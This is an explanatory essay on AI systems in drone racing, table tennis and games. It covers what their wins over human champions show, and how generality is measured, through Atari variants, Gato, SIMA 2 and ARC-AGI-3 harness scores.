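*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winning system, which came from the Delft laboratory that had also won the 2019 contest. The peer-reviewed journal *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. The paper describes a flight plan with the positions of the gates, which the drone used to work out where it was, although the Live Science article claims that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course.

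MonoRace's policy network has three layers of 64 units, small enough to run on the simple chip that controls the drone's flight. Swift left the individual motors to conventional software, while MonoRace's network commands all four directly, 500 times a second. At 100 kilometres per hour, about the drone's top speed, the distances are:

| Interval | Length | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Between motor commands | 2 ms | 5.6 cm |
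| Between camera images | 11 ms | 31 cm |
| Typical human reaction time | 200 ms | 5.6 m |

MonoRace's reaction time is longer than the first figure, because the network cannot respond to something until the camera has recorded it and the computer has interpreted the image. To compensate for this delay, the program matches each image with the motion data from the moment the camera took it, then calculates the drone's current position from there. In simulation, this cut the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. Human pilots know the course and start turning in advance, so they do not travel 5.6 metres before responding to each turn. Their slower reactions matter most when something unexpected happens.

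Swift's developers had used motion capture to measure their simulator's errors. The Delft team had no motion capture in the hall, so it varied the simulated drone's properties, such as drag and motor response, typically by 40% or 50%. A network that could fly all these simulated drones had a good chance of flying the real one. MonoRace's real finishing times closely matched the simulated ones, but its crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

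### Speed and reliability

The team trained several networks, and the faster ones generally crashed more. The most cautious network took about 23 seconds to fly two laps, passing 22 gates, and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88%). If it was equally likely to fail at each gate, it failed at about one in 180. A drone that failed at one gate in 50 would complete 64% of its flights.

A faster network, which won the time trial for AI teams, completed five of seven flights. Both crashes happened because vibration pushed the IMU past its 16 g limit and it stopped giving sensible readings. The drone's thrust alone reached only about 7 g. The team then added a rule that replaced a reading with the acceleration expected from the motor commands if the two differed by more than about 2 g. The network completed all three flights with this rule and two of four without it. These are very few flights, but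 the recorded data from one crash also show that the corrected calculation would have tracked the drone's path accurately.

The camera's cable also bent under hard acceleration and picked up interference from other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. One drone finished both laps with half its images corrupted. Another flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

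Crashes also knocked the camera out of position on its flexible mount. To correct for this, the team flew a drone around the track using one of the safer networks and calculated where the gates should have appeared in the images for various camera angles. It then chose the angle at which these positions best overlapped the gates in the actual images. The European Space Agency (ESA) quotes Stavrow Bahnam as saying that the team had too little time to repair and recalibrate a crashed drone properly and had to reuse it.

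MonoRace had a large lead over the other AI teams, of which there were 13 according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. The drone that came third in the time trial had the same hardware as MonoRace but reached only 43 kilometres per hour in that event. Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*. MonoRace did less well when four autonomous drones raced at once. It could not detect other drones, flew into one while lapping it and came third.

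### Three wins over human champions

After the time trial, the best AI drones and the best human pilots competed in a knockout tournament with one race per round. MonoRace beat three former world champions in a row. It finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 seconds in the semi-final.

The official results list no finishing time for any of MonoRace's three human opponents, or for either side in the final, so speeds in those races cannot be compared directly. From the semi-finals onwards, the fastest time listed for a human pilot was 19.14 seconds, in a race without MonoRace, so the drone was probably a good deal faster. But each champion raced it only once, and by the standard used earlier, three straight wins rule out only a true win rate below about 37%.

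### Minchan Kim's win in January 2026

The next championship took place in Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026. Each drone again carried one camera and an IMU. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, by a team from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. The Delft team came second with 12.832 seconds. Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, then beat TII's drone 5–4 in a best-of-nine match. That drone had been faster than the Delft team's at the same event, but Kim had not beaten MonoRace.

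In the TII article *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) writes that Kim often let the drone lead in the early races while he flew clean, controlled lines. The drone sometimes crashed, and in the ninth race it hit a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a member of the losing team, said that Kim had also fallen during the match but had been able to carry on. She also said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the drone's camera, and that disturbed air from another drone could make it lose control.

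TII had tested an earlier drone against Kim in two halls. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, used one hall with motion-capture equipment, where they had developed the system, and another without it. The results for the drone in this table all come from flights with its own sensors:

| Hall | Pilot | Laps | Average lap | Best lap | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With motion capture | Kim | 196 | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 5 |
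| With motion capture | Drone | 6 | 4.65 s | 4.40 s | 0 |
| Without motion capture | Kim | 63 | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 2 |
| Without motion capture | Drone | 45 | 6.02 s | 5.92 s | 4 |

The drone's better average in the first hall is weak evidence that it was faster, because Kim's average includes one lap of 15.75 seconds. Without that lap, his average would also be about 4.65 seconds. His best lap was much faster than the drone's in both halls. The drone was more consistent, but it crashed four times in the second hall. Three of those crashes were collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them.

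The professional pilots' speeds also differed widely in these tests. In the first hall, the drone was roughly level with Kim but far faster than the other two, who averaged 6.51 and 7.71 seconds. A win over "a professional pilot" could therefore be by a narrow or a wide margin, depending on the pilot.

Autonomous drones have beaten the recorded times of several champions on clear tracks that the drones knew in advance. This does not establish that drones have surpassed human pilots overall, because a race also tests whether a pilot can avoid a rival and recover from a mistake. Swift's results against champions were close, MonoRace raced each of its opponents only once, and Kim, a human pilot, won the longest match since then 5–4 against TII's drone. That score does not show that Kim was better than the drone, but it suggests that the best human pilots can still win.

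### How Ace plays table tennis

Unlike drone racers, who can mostly ignore their opponents, table-tennis players have to respond to every shot. Researchers have built table-tennis robots since 1983. According to Sony AI (2026), most of them had played only friendly rallies, and none had played competitively above amateur level.

In April 2026 *Nature* published *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot*, a peer-reviewed paper on Sony's robot Ace. Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026) call Ace the first autonomous system in the physical world to compete with elite players. Sony had earlier built the racing program Gran Turismo Sophy.

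Ace's sensors are around the court instead of on the robot. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes nine ordinary cameras that locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres. Three more systems measure its spin up to 700 times a second, using mirrors and telephoto lenses to follow the ball. Their sensors are event-based, meaning each pixel registers only changes in brightness, so they can record motion too fast for an ordinary camera. Ace needs the spin measurements because spin bends the ball's path and changes how it bounces.

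The robot's arm has eight joints, the minimum for competitive shots according to Peter Dürr, who led the project (Onmanorama, *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players*, 2026). Three joints position the racket, two set its angle, and three control the speed and strength of the shot.

Ace responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite human player. A ball hit at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres before Ace can respond. It crosses the 2.74-metre table in 137 milliseconds, before a person can respond, so people have to predict such a shot, partly from the way the opponent moves.

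Sony trained Ace's strokes entirely in simulation, using two neural networks. The policy, which controls the arm, received imperfect measurements like those it would get in a match. The other network was a value function that judged the policy's actions, called a privileged critic because it also received exact information from the simulator. If noisy measurements made the spin look weaker than it was, for example, the critic could still judge the stroke by the true spin. With this more reliable feedback, the policy learned to combine its measurements and anticipate the ball's path. The policy did not need the critic during a match. Swift's developers had trained their drone in the same way.

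Ace learned its serves separately. A search program tried many serving motions in simulation to find ones with high speed and spin, which the team then tested on the real robot.

### The matches of April 2025

In the matches reported in *Nature*, Ace played five elite players and two professionals under official rules with licensed umpires. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained about 20 hours a week, but did not necessarily make a living from the sport, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. The professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, played in the Japanese professional league.

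Ace beat three of the five elite players and lost to both professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that in those matches Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals. On this evidence, Ace played at about the level of the elite group and well below the professionals.

Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together won eight that way. It also returned more than 75% of shots spinning at up to about 72 turns a second. The human players scored mostly with fast topspin shots, and they hit their winning shots harder than usual. Ace's winning shots were much like its others, which suggests it won points more through consistency than by attacking.

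### Sony's account of later wins

Sony kept improving Ace after submitting the paper. In December 2025 the robot played four new opponents and beat both elite players and one of the two professionals, Mayuka Taira. It then played eight professionals between February and April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it beat seven of them at least once. This is the company's own account and has not been peer-reviewed.

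| Player | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

The full results include Ace's defeats, which makes the account more credible. Sony also provides video highlights. But five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. Some players had reached their best world rankings years earlier, and three of the seven professionals Ace beat had no world ranking in April 2026.

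Sony states that all the matches followed official competition rules, but four games ended 11–10, and the international rules require a two-point lead once both sides have ten. Sony may have used a variant in which the next point decides the game. This would have applied equally to both sides, so it probably made little difference.

A more important advantage for Ace was that its opponents had never played it before, while Sony had trained it on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals. People may need time to find a program's weakness, as they did with KataGo. Shiomi did worse in her second session, but Sony was improving the robot during this period, so the result does not show whether practice against Ace would help.

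Ace's strongest results are its wins over Kihara, then ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, because both matches had outside umpires. Hirano thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th place among men, because men's more powerful shots could break through its defence. Even 50th among men may be generous, since Ace lost every match to Ono, whose best ranking was 296. Ace has beaten some world-class professionals but is not superhuman, and Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, agreed in April 2026 that some people were still better.

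### Sight and reaction against spin and experience

Ace reacts more than ten times as fast as an elite player and sees the ball from many sides at once, whereas a person sees it from one end of the table and cannot measure its spin directly. Sony reduced the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds for the 2026 matches, so part of Ace's progress came from increasing an advantage that players cannot match through training.

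Sony also gave Ace a larger policy network, stronger motors and a base more than 4 kilograms lighter, and rewarded it for moving early to where it would meet the ball. Ace now hits about as fast as the professionals it played, but it cannot produce their heaviest spin.

Its simulator also still has errors. On very fast smashes, the simulated ball slowed down and dropped sooner than a real one does, so shots that landed on the table in the simulator could fly too far in a match. The team discovered this only when Ace began to play stronger people, whose shots were harder than any in its earlier data. Ace also tends to hit the ball soon after it bounces, even when stepping back would give it more options.

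Against a person, Hirano can guess what the opponent expects and try to unsettle them when they fall behind. She found Ace harder to play because she could do neither, and it played the next point the same way after a mistake. But Stone says Ace has so far learned mostly about individual strokes and has more to learn about choosing shots within a rally and changing its plan over a match.

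## What success at one task shows about general capability

When a program such as AlphaZero beats everyone at chess, people tend to draw three conclusions that each need separate evidence: that the trained system can do other tasks, that its training method would work elsewhere, and that its success predicts progress in other fields. AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, for example, but the same training method also produced a superhuman Go player.

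### Changing a game after training

A player who understands a game should cope with a small change to it. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) tested this with Breakout, an Atari game where a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. They trained a neural network on the standard game with A3C, a reinforcement learning method, then had it play altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and plans backwards from the points it could earn.

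| Altered version | A3C, images only | A3C, with object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear in a new place | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, and moving the paddle or adding a wall hardly changed its score. A3C did badly on every modified version, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard game, so the size of its drop is unknown. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what researchers commonly use for Atari, so it may have played poorly even on the standard game.

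In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 200 million frames per game, then tested them on modified versions, most of which were easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and agents had learned to judge the ball's height from that paddle. When the researchers kept the paddle still while the ball travelled towards the agent, agents that relied on this shortcut played worse, even though the ball was still visible.

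About 130 volunteers also played 15 of the games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Their scores rose in 13 games and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Its average across a larger set of altered games was still higher than that of human experts.

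The comparison slightly favoured the volunteers, who could keep learning while they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. That may explain some of the volunteers' improvement, but not why an agent gets worse at an easier game. The more likely reason is that training never penalised the shortcut, just as self-play never penalised KataGo's neglect of rings. Agents given a list of objects instead of pixels were mostly unaffected by changes of colour, but they also did much worse when the gameplay changed.

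### One network for hundreds of tasks

DeepMind had used one design for 49 Atari games but trained a separate network for each. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained a single network, Gato, on 604 control tasks, text and captioned images. They converted all the data, including button presses and robot arm movements, into sequences of numbers. Gato learned to predict the next number, much as a language model predicts the next word.

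Gato learned the control tasks mostly by imitating many specialist agents that had already learned them by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half the specialist's score in more than 450 of the 604 tasks, and matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari matched or beat the human average in 44 games, so training on a wider range of tasks seems to have reduced Gato's skill somewhat, at least at this size. Reed and colleagues had kept the network small enough to control a robot in real time.

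DeepMind researchers also tested whether Gato's broad training helped it learn new tasks. They left four tasks out of the training data for a smaller version of Gato, then trained it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. The earlier training helped in two simulated control tasks and a navigation task, but not in Atari boxing, where a network that started from random weights did better.

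Gato's best result on a new task was in controlling a robot arm. In its earlier training data, the arm had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, and some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on the new task alone. Skills carried over between similar tasks, but only after retraining. Gato shows that one network can hold many skills, but it provides little evidence of general capability.

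### What people supply to the training method

The case for a general training method is stronger, but it depends on how much people contribute to each task. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed that DeepMind's Go programs had started from a blank slate. The developers had built in tree search, the rules of the game and a type of network suited to a board. Marcus concluded that AI needed more built-in structure.

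He was right that the slate was not blank. But tree search is useful in many games, so building it in does not make the method specific to Go. MuZero later weakened another part of the objection, because its search worked without the rules. Outside board games, however, people usually have to supply more:

| System | Where it practised | What earned reward | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
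| AlphaZero | The exact game in software | Winning | Tree search and the network's design |
| AlphaTensor | Exact arithmetic | Using fewer multiplications | Practice tables with known solutions |
| Plasma controller on TCV | A physics simulator | The right current, shape and position | Likely ranges for the plasma's properties |
| Swift | A simulator corrected with real flights | Progress towards the next gate | A map of the track |
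| Language model learning mathematics | Problems with checkable answers | A correct answer | An enormous amount of human writing |

All five systems use reinforcement learning, so the method can be applied to very different tasks. But specialists had to adapt it to each one by finding a safe place for the system to practise and a score that measured what they wanted. AlphaChip's developers had a safe place to practise and a score, but the score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout.

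Language models are the best evidence that the method carries over. As Dharna and colleagues explain, developers first train such a model on internet data, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and programming. In one common version, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely:

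adjustment for an answer ∝ its reward − the average reward of the group

If one answer in four is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. AlphaGo's self-play training worked in much the same way. But a language model begins this stage with a lot of knowledge from human writing. If it started with random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, it would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no reward to learn from.

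The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, gives two conditions for this kind of training in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model must already know enough about the field, and there must be an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Such checks exist for Go and programming but not for running a school.

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible, for example, needs to see, remember where it buried its nuts, and deal with other squirrels. They offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

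Blüml and colleagues conclude from their Atari tests that reward alone is not enough. Their results do not quite refute the hypothesis that reward is enough, because the agents got high rewards in the games they trained on, and standard Pong never required them to watch the ball instead of the opponent. The hypothesis is still hard to test, since its defenders can always reply that the environment was not rich enough. In practice, someone has to build an environment in which shortcuts fail.

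In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton accepted that game-playing agents had been confined to simulators with clear rewards, and that training on human text had made AI much broader. But they argued that human data would soon run out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn mainly from acting in the world. They cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. Software could check every step of these proofs, so the example supports their argument much better in mathematics than in medicine or education. For such fields, they suggested rewards based on measurements such as heart rate or exam results. These are slower to collect than proof checks and easier to game.

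### How to measure generality

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a formula that scores an agent across every environment a computer could simulate:

intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight.

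Suppose there are only two environments, with complexity K equal to 3 and 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the more complex environment and 0 in the simpler one gets a total of 0.031. An agent that scores 0.5 in both gets 0.078 and ranks higher. Perfect play in a single game therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's total under this measure.

The formula precisely distinguishes skill from generality, but nobody can use it directly because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. The value of K also depends on the programming language used to define it. A practical test has to use a small sample of tasks, so whoever chooses them decides what the test counts as general.

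François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task may reveal little about a system's intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it practises. By this standard, the enormous amount of practice that DQN and AlphaZero needed counts against them, however well they played afterwards.

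Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency also has a drawback. Someone who needs a plasma controller is better served by a system that learns slowly in a simulator but works well than by one that learns quickly but never performs as well. Efficiency matters most when a system meets situations its developers did not prepare it for, which is also when general capability matters.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a simpler approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023), named after artificial general intelligence. They rated performance and generality separately, comparing systems with skilled adults at every level above the lowest:

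| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Smart speakers | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
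| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The table separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can attempt, which headlines tend to mix up. AlphaZero was far better at its task than ChatGPT was at almost anything, while ChatGPT could attempt thousands of tasks that AlphaZero could not. Getting better at chess does not move a system towards the general column. But each system in that column gets a single grade, even though its abilities may be very uneven, as general models' results in games show.

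### Language models at chess, poker and Pokémon

In August 2025, Google's Kaggle site held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. In an earlier round, one model lost all four of its games because it kept proposing illegal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated the winner's strength at about 1,200 Elo, the level of a casual player. A player with that rating would be expected to score about one point in 10,000 games against someone rated 2,800. These models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that a model could discuss chess fluently and still play much worse than a specialised program from the 1990s.

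Kaggle added two-player poker in early 2026. The models again played one another, so the rankings do not show how they would do against professionals or Libratus. Reports of general models playing chess or poker should also state which tools the models had, because a model that can run code could start Stockfish and copy its moves, and winning that way would not show that the model itself can play chess.

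Long video games require a player to keep track of a goal for many hours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. According to Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 has also beaten the game, playing from screenshots. Neither model was built for the game, so these wins are better evidence of general capability than a win by a specialized system would be. But millions of children have finished Pokémon, and there are many guides to it online, so it tests persistence more than the ability to work out something new.

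### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar worlds

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The developers started with a small version of Google's language model Gemini and trained it in ten virtual worlds, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The agent follows instructions such as "craft a stone axe", and it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1.

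Without this extra training, the same small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Broad knowledge from text and images was not enough for the models to act in these worlds.

The developers then tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. On a subset of the tasks, people new to the games succeeded on their first attempts about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. SIMA 2's developers say it approaches these beginners' level, but they warn against reading too much into the comparison, because people often ran out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. The beginners also learned the controls and the layout within two or three tasks, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wanted to measure.

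SIMA 2 could also improve in ASKA without new human demonstrations. A Gemini model scored SIMA 2's attempts at a fixed set of tasks from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts until its results passed 50, the threshold for success. In another version, Gemini also generated the tasks. This reduces what people must supply, although they still wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them to match human judgements. The improvement was measured by the same scores that guided the training, so some of it may reflect attempts that scored higher without being better.

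Learning to play games made the model worse at other tasks. After training, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. The developers call this a minor regression. That seems to understate the drop, but the model kept most of its earlier abilities, none of which an agent trained only on games would have had.

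### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but must work out what these actions do and how to win without instructions. A game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a program pressing buttons at random could not get past the introductory levels, even in a million steps.

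*Schema* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs to model unknown games, reports that the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for the organisers' tests, and 55 private games for a competition. Keeping games secret makes it harder to train on them in advance. ARC Prize had reason to worry about such training. In one of its earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colour code without being told it, which strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

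The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system that matches the baseline gets full credit for the level. If it takes more actions, the credit falls with the square of the ratio:

credit = (human actions / system's actions)²

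If people typically need 20 actions to finish a level and the system needs 40, it scores 25% for that level. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. According to *VISTA* (2026), a system that beats the human baseline can score up to 115% for a level, but its score for the game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that a system won 60% of the games.

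When the benchmark was released, the best general model scored 0.50%. Human testers completed every game between them, though not every person completes them all. In a 2025 preview of the benchmark, a small reinforcement learning system led the AI entries with 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

The models' low scores seem to have come partly from difficulty understanding the pictures, not only from poor reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini needed an average of 29 steps per level in these games, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. The evidence is limited because there were only five games and the researchers could not copy the spatial parts exactly.

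### Two harnesses, two scores

A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it the images and carry out its actions. The harness also determines what information the model keeps from one turn to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, condensed long conversations so that the model could still use information from them.

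ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this meant keeping the model's internal reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives these results for the semi-private games:

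| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and that the site had made the same mistake. In that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. Memory also mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

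The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under it by writing good notes. The adapter seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because human players can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

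This does not make Astra superhuman at these games in the sense used for chess and Go, because the baseline is the median of ordinary people playing for the first time, not the best players. Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. If the adapter's $18,817 paid for one run through the 55 semi-private games, Astra cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 per game finished.

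Other developers have since reported high scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's software. The model's official score is 30.16%, but the two figures may not be comparable because Strands Agents presumably tested it on the public games, which anyone can study in advance. *VISTA*, from October 2026, tests a visual harness for Opus 5 and Sol only on the 25 public games.

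A harness can also add abilities that the human testers did not have. When one harness let Astra run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize rightly treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools. A user who wants a task done may care only about that combined performance.

Astra's official result is much better evidence of general capability than a win by AlphaZero or Sophy. One model worked out dozens of unfamiliar games without retraining between them. OpenAI may have trained it on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects developers did for the earlier tests, but the games were secret and their designers deliberately made them different from one another. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are small and predictable,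 and each has a definite solution, unlike most problems outside a test.

### Do victories predict progress elsewhere?

Simon and his colleagues expected a chess machine to reveal the core of human thought, but Deep Blue did not. AlphaGo's success has been better evidence of progress towards general capability. Plaat describes the progression from chess programs to self-play as a move from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence", because the later methods relied less on knowledge of a particular game. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train the most general models.

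But someone predicting from AlphaGo alone would not have foreseen that language models would gain their breadth by learning to predict human text. They did so using the transformer, which was introduced the year after the match with Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero's success without human data pointed in almost the opposite direction. The 2016 win was a good sign for reinforcement learning, but it gave little indication of which other fields would follow, or when.

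How hard a task is for people has been a particularly bad guide to how hard it is for AI. *SIMA 2* cites Moravec's paradox, that machines find chess easier than clearing a dinner table. The two conditions in *ARC-AGI-3*, prior knowledge and an exact check, are a better guide. They fit the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, and the slower progress in fields where answers can't be scored automatically. But *ARC-AGI-3* also said that the latest models had limited ability to handle unfamiliar domains. Astra's score six months later suggests that this limit was less firm than the paper implied, at least for small games.

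ARC Prize argues that its tests have predicted progress well. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models did unusually well on the first ARC test in late 2024, and capable programming agents followed during 2025. However, this is a single case that the organisation picked out afterwards. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, its designers predicted that AI systems would need far more actions than people, even in games the systems solved. But once the strongest models had worked out how a game operated, they usually finished it about as efficiently as a person.
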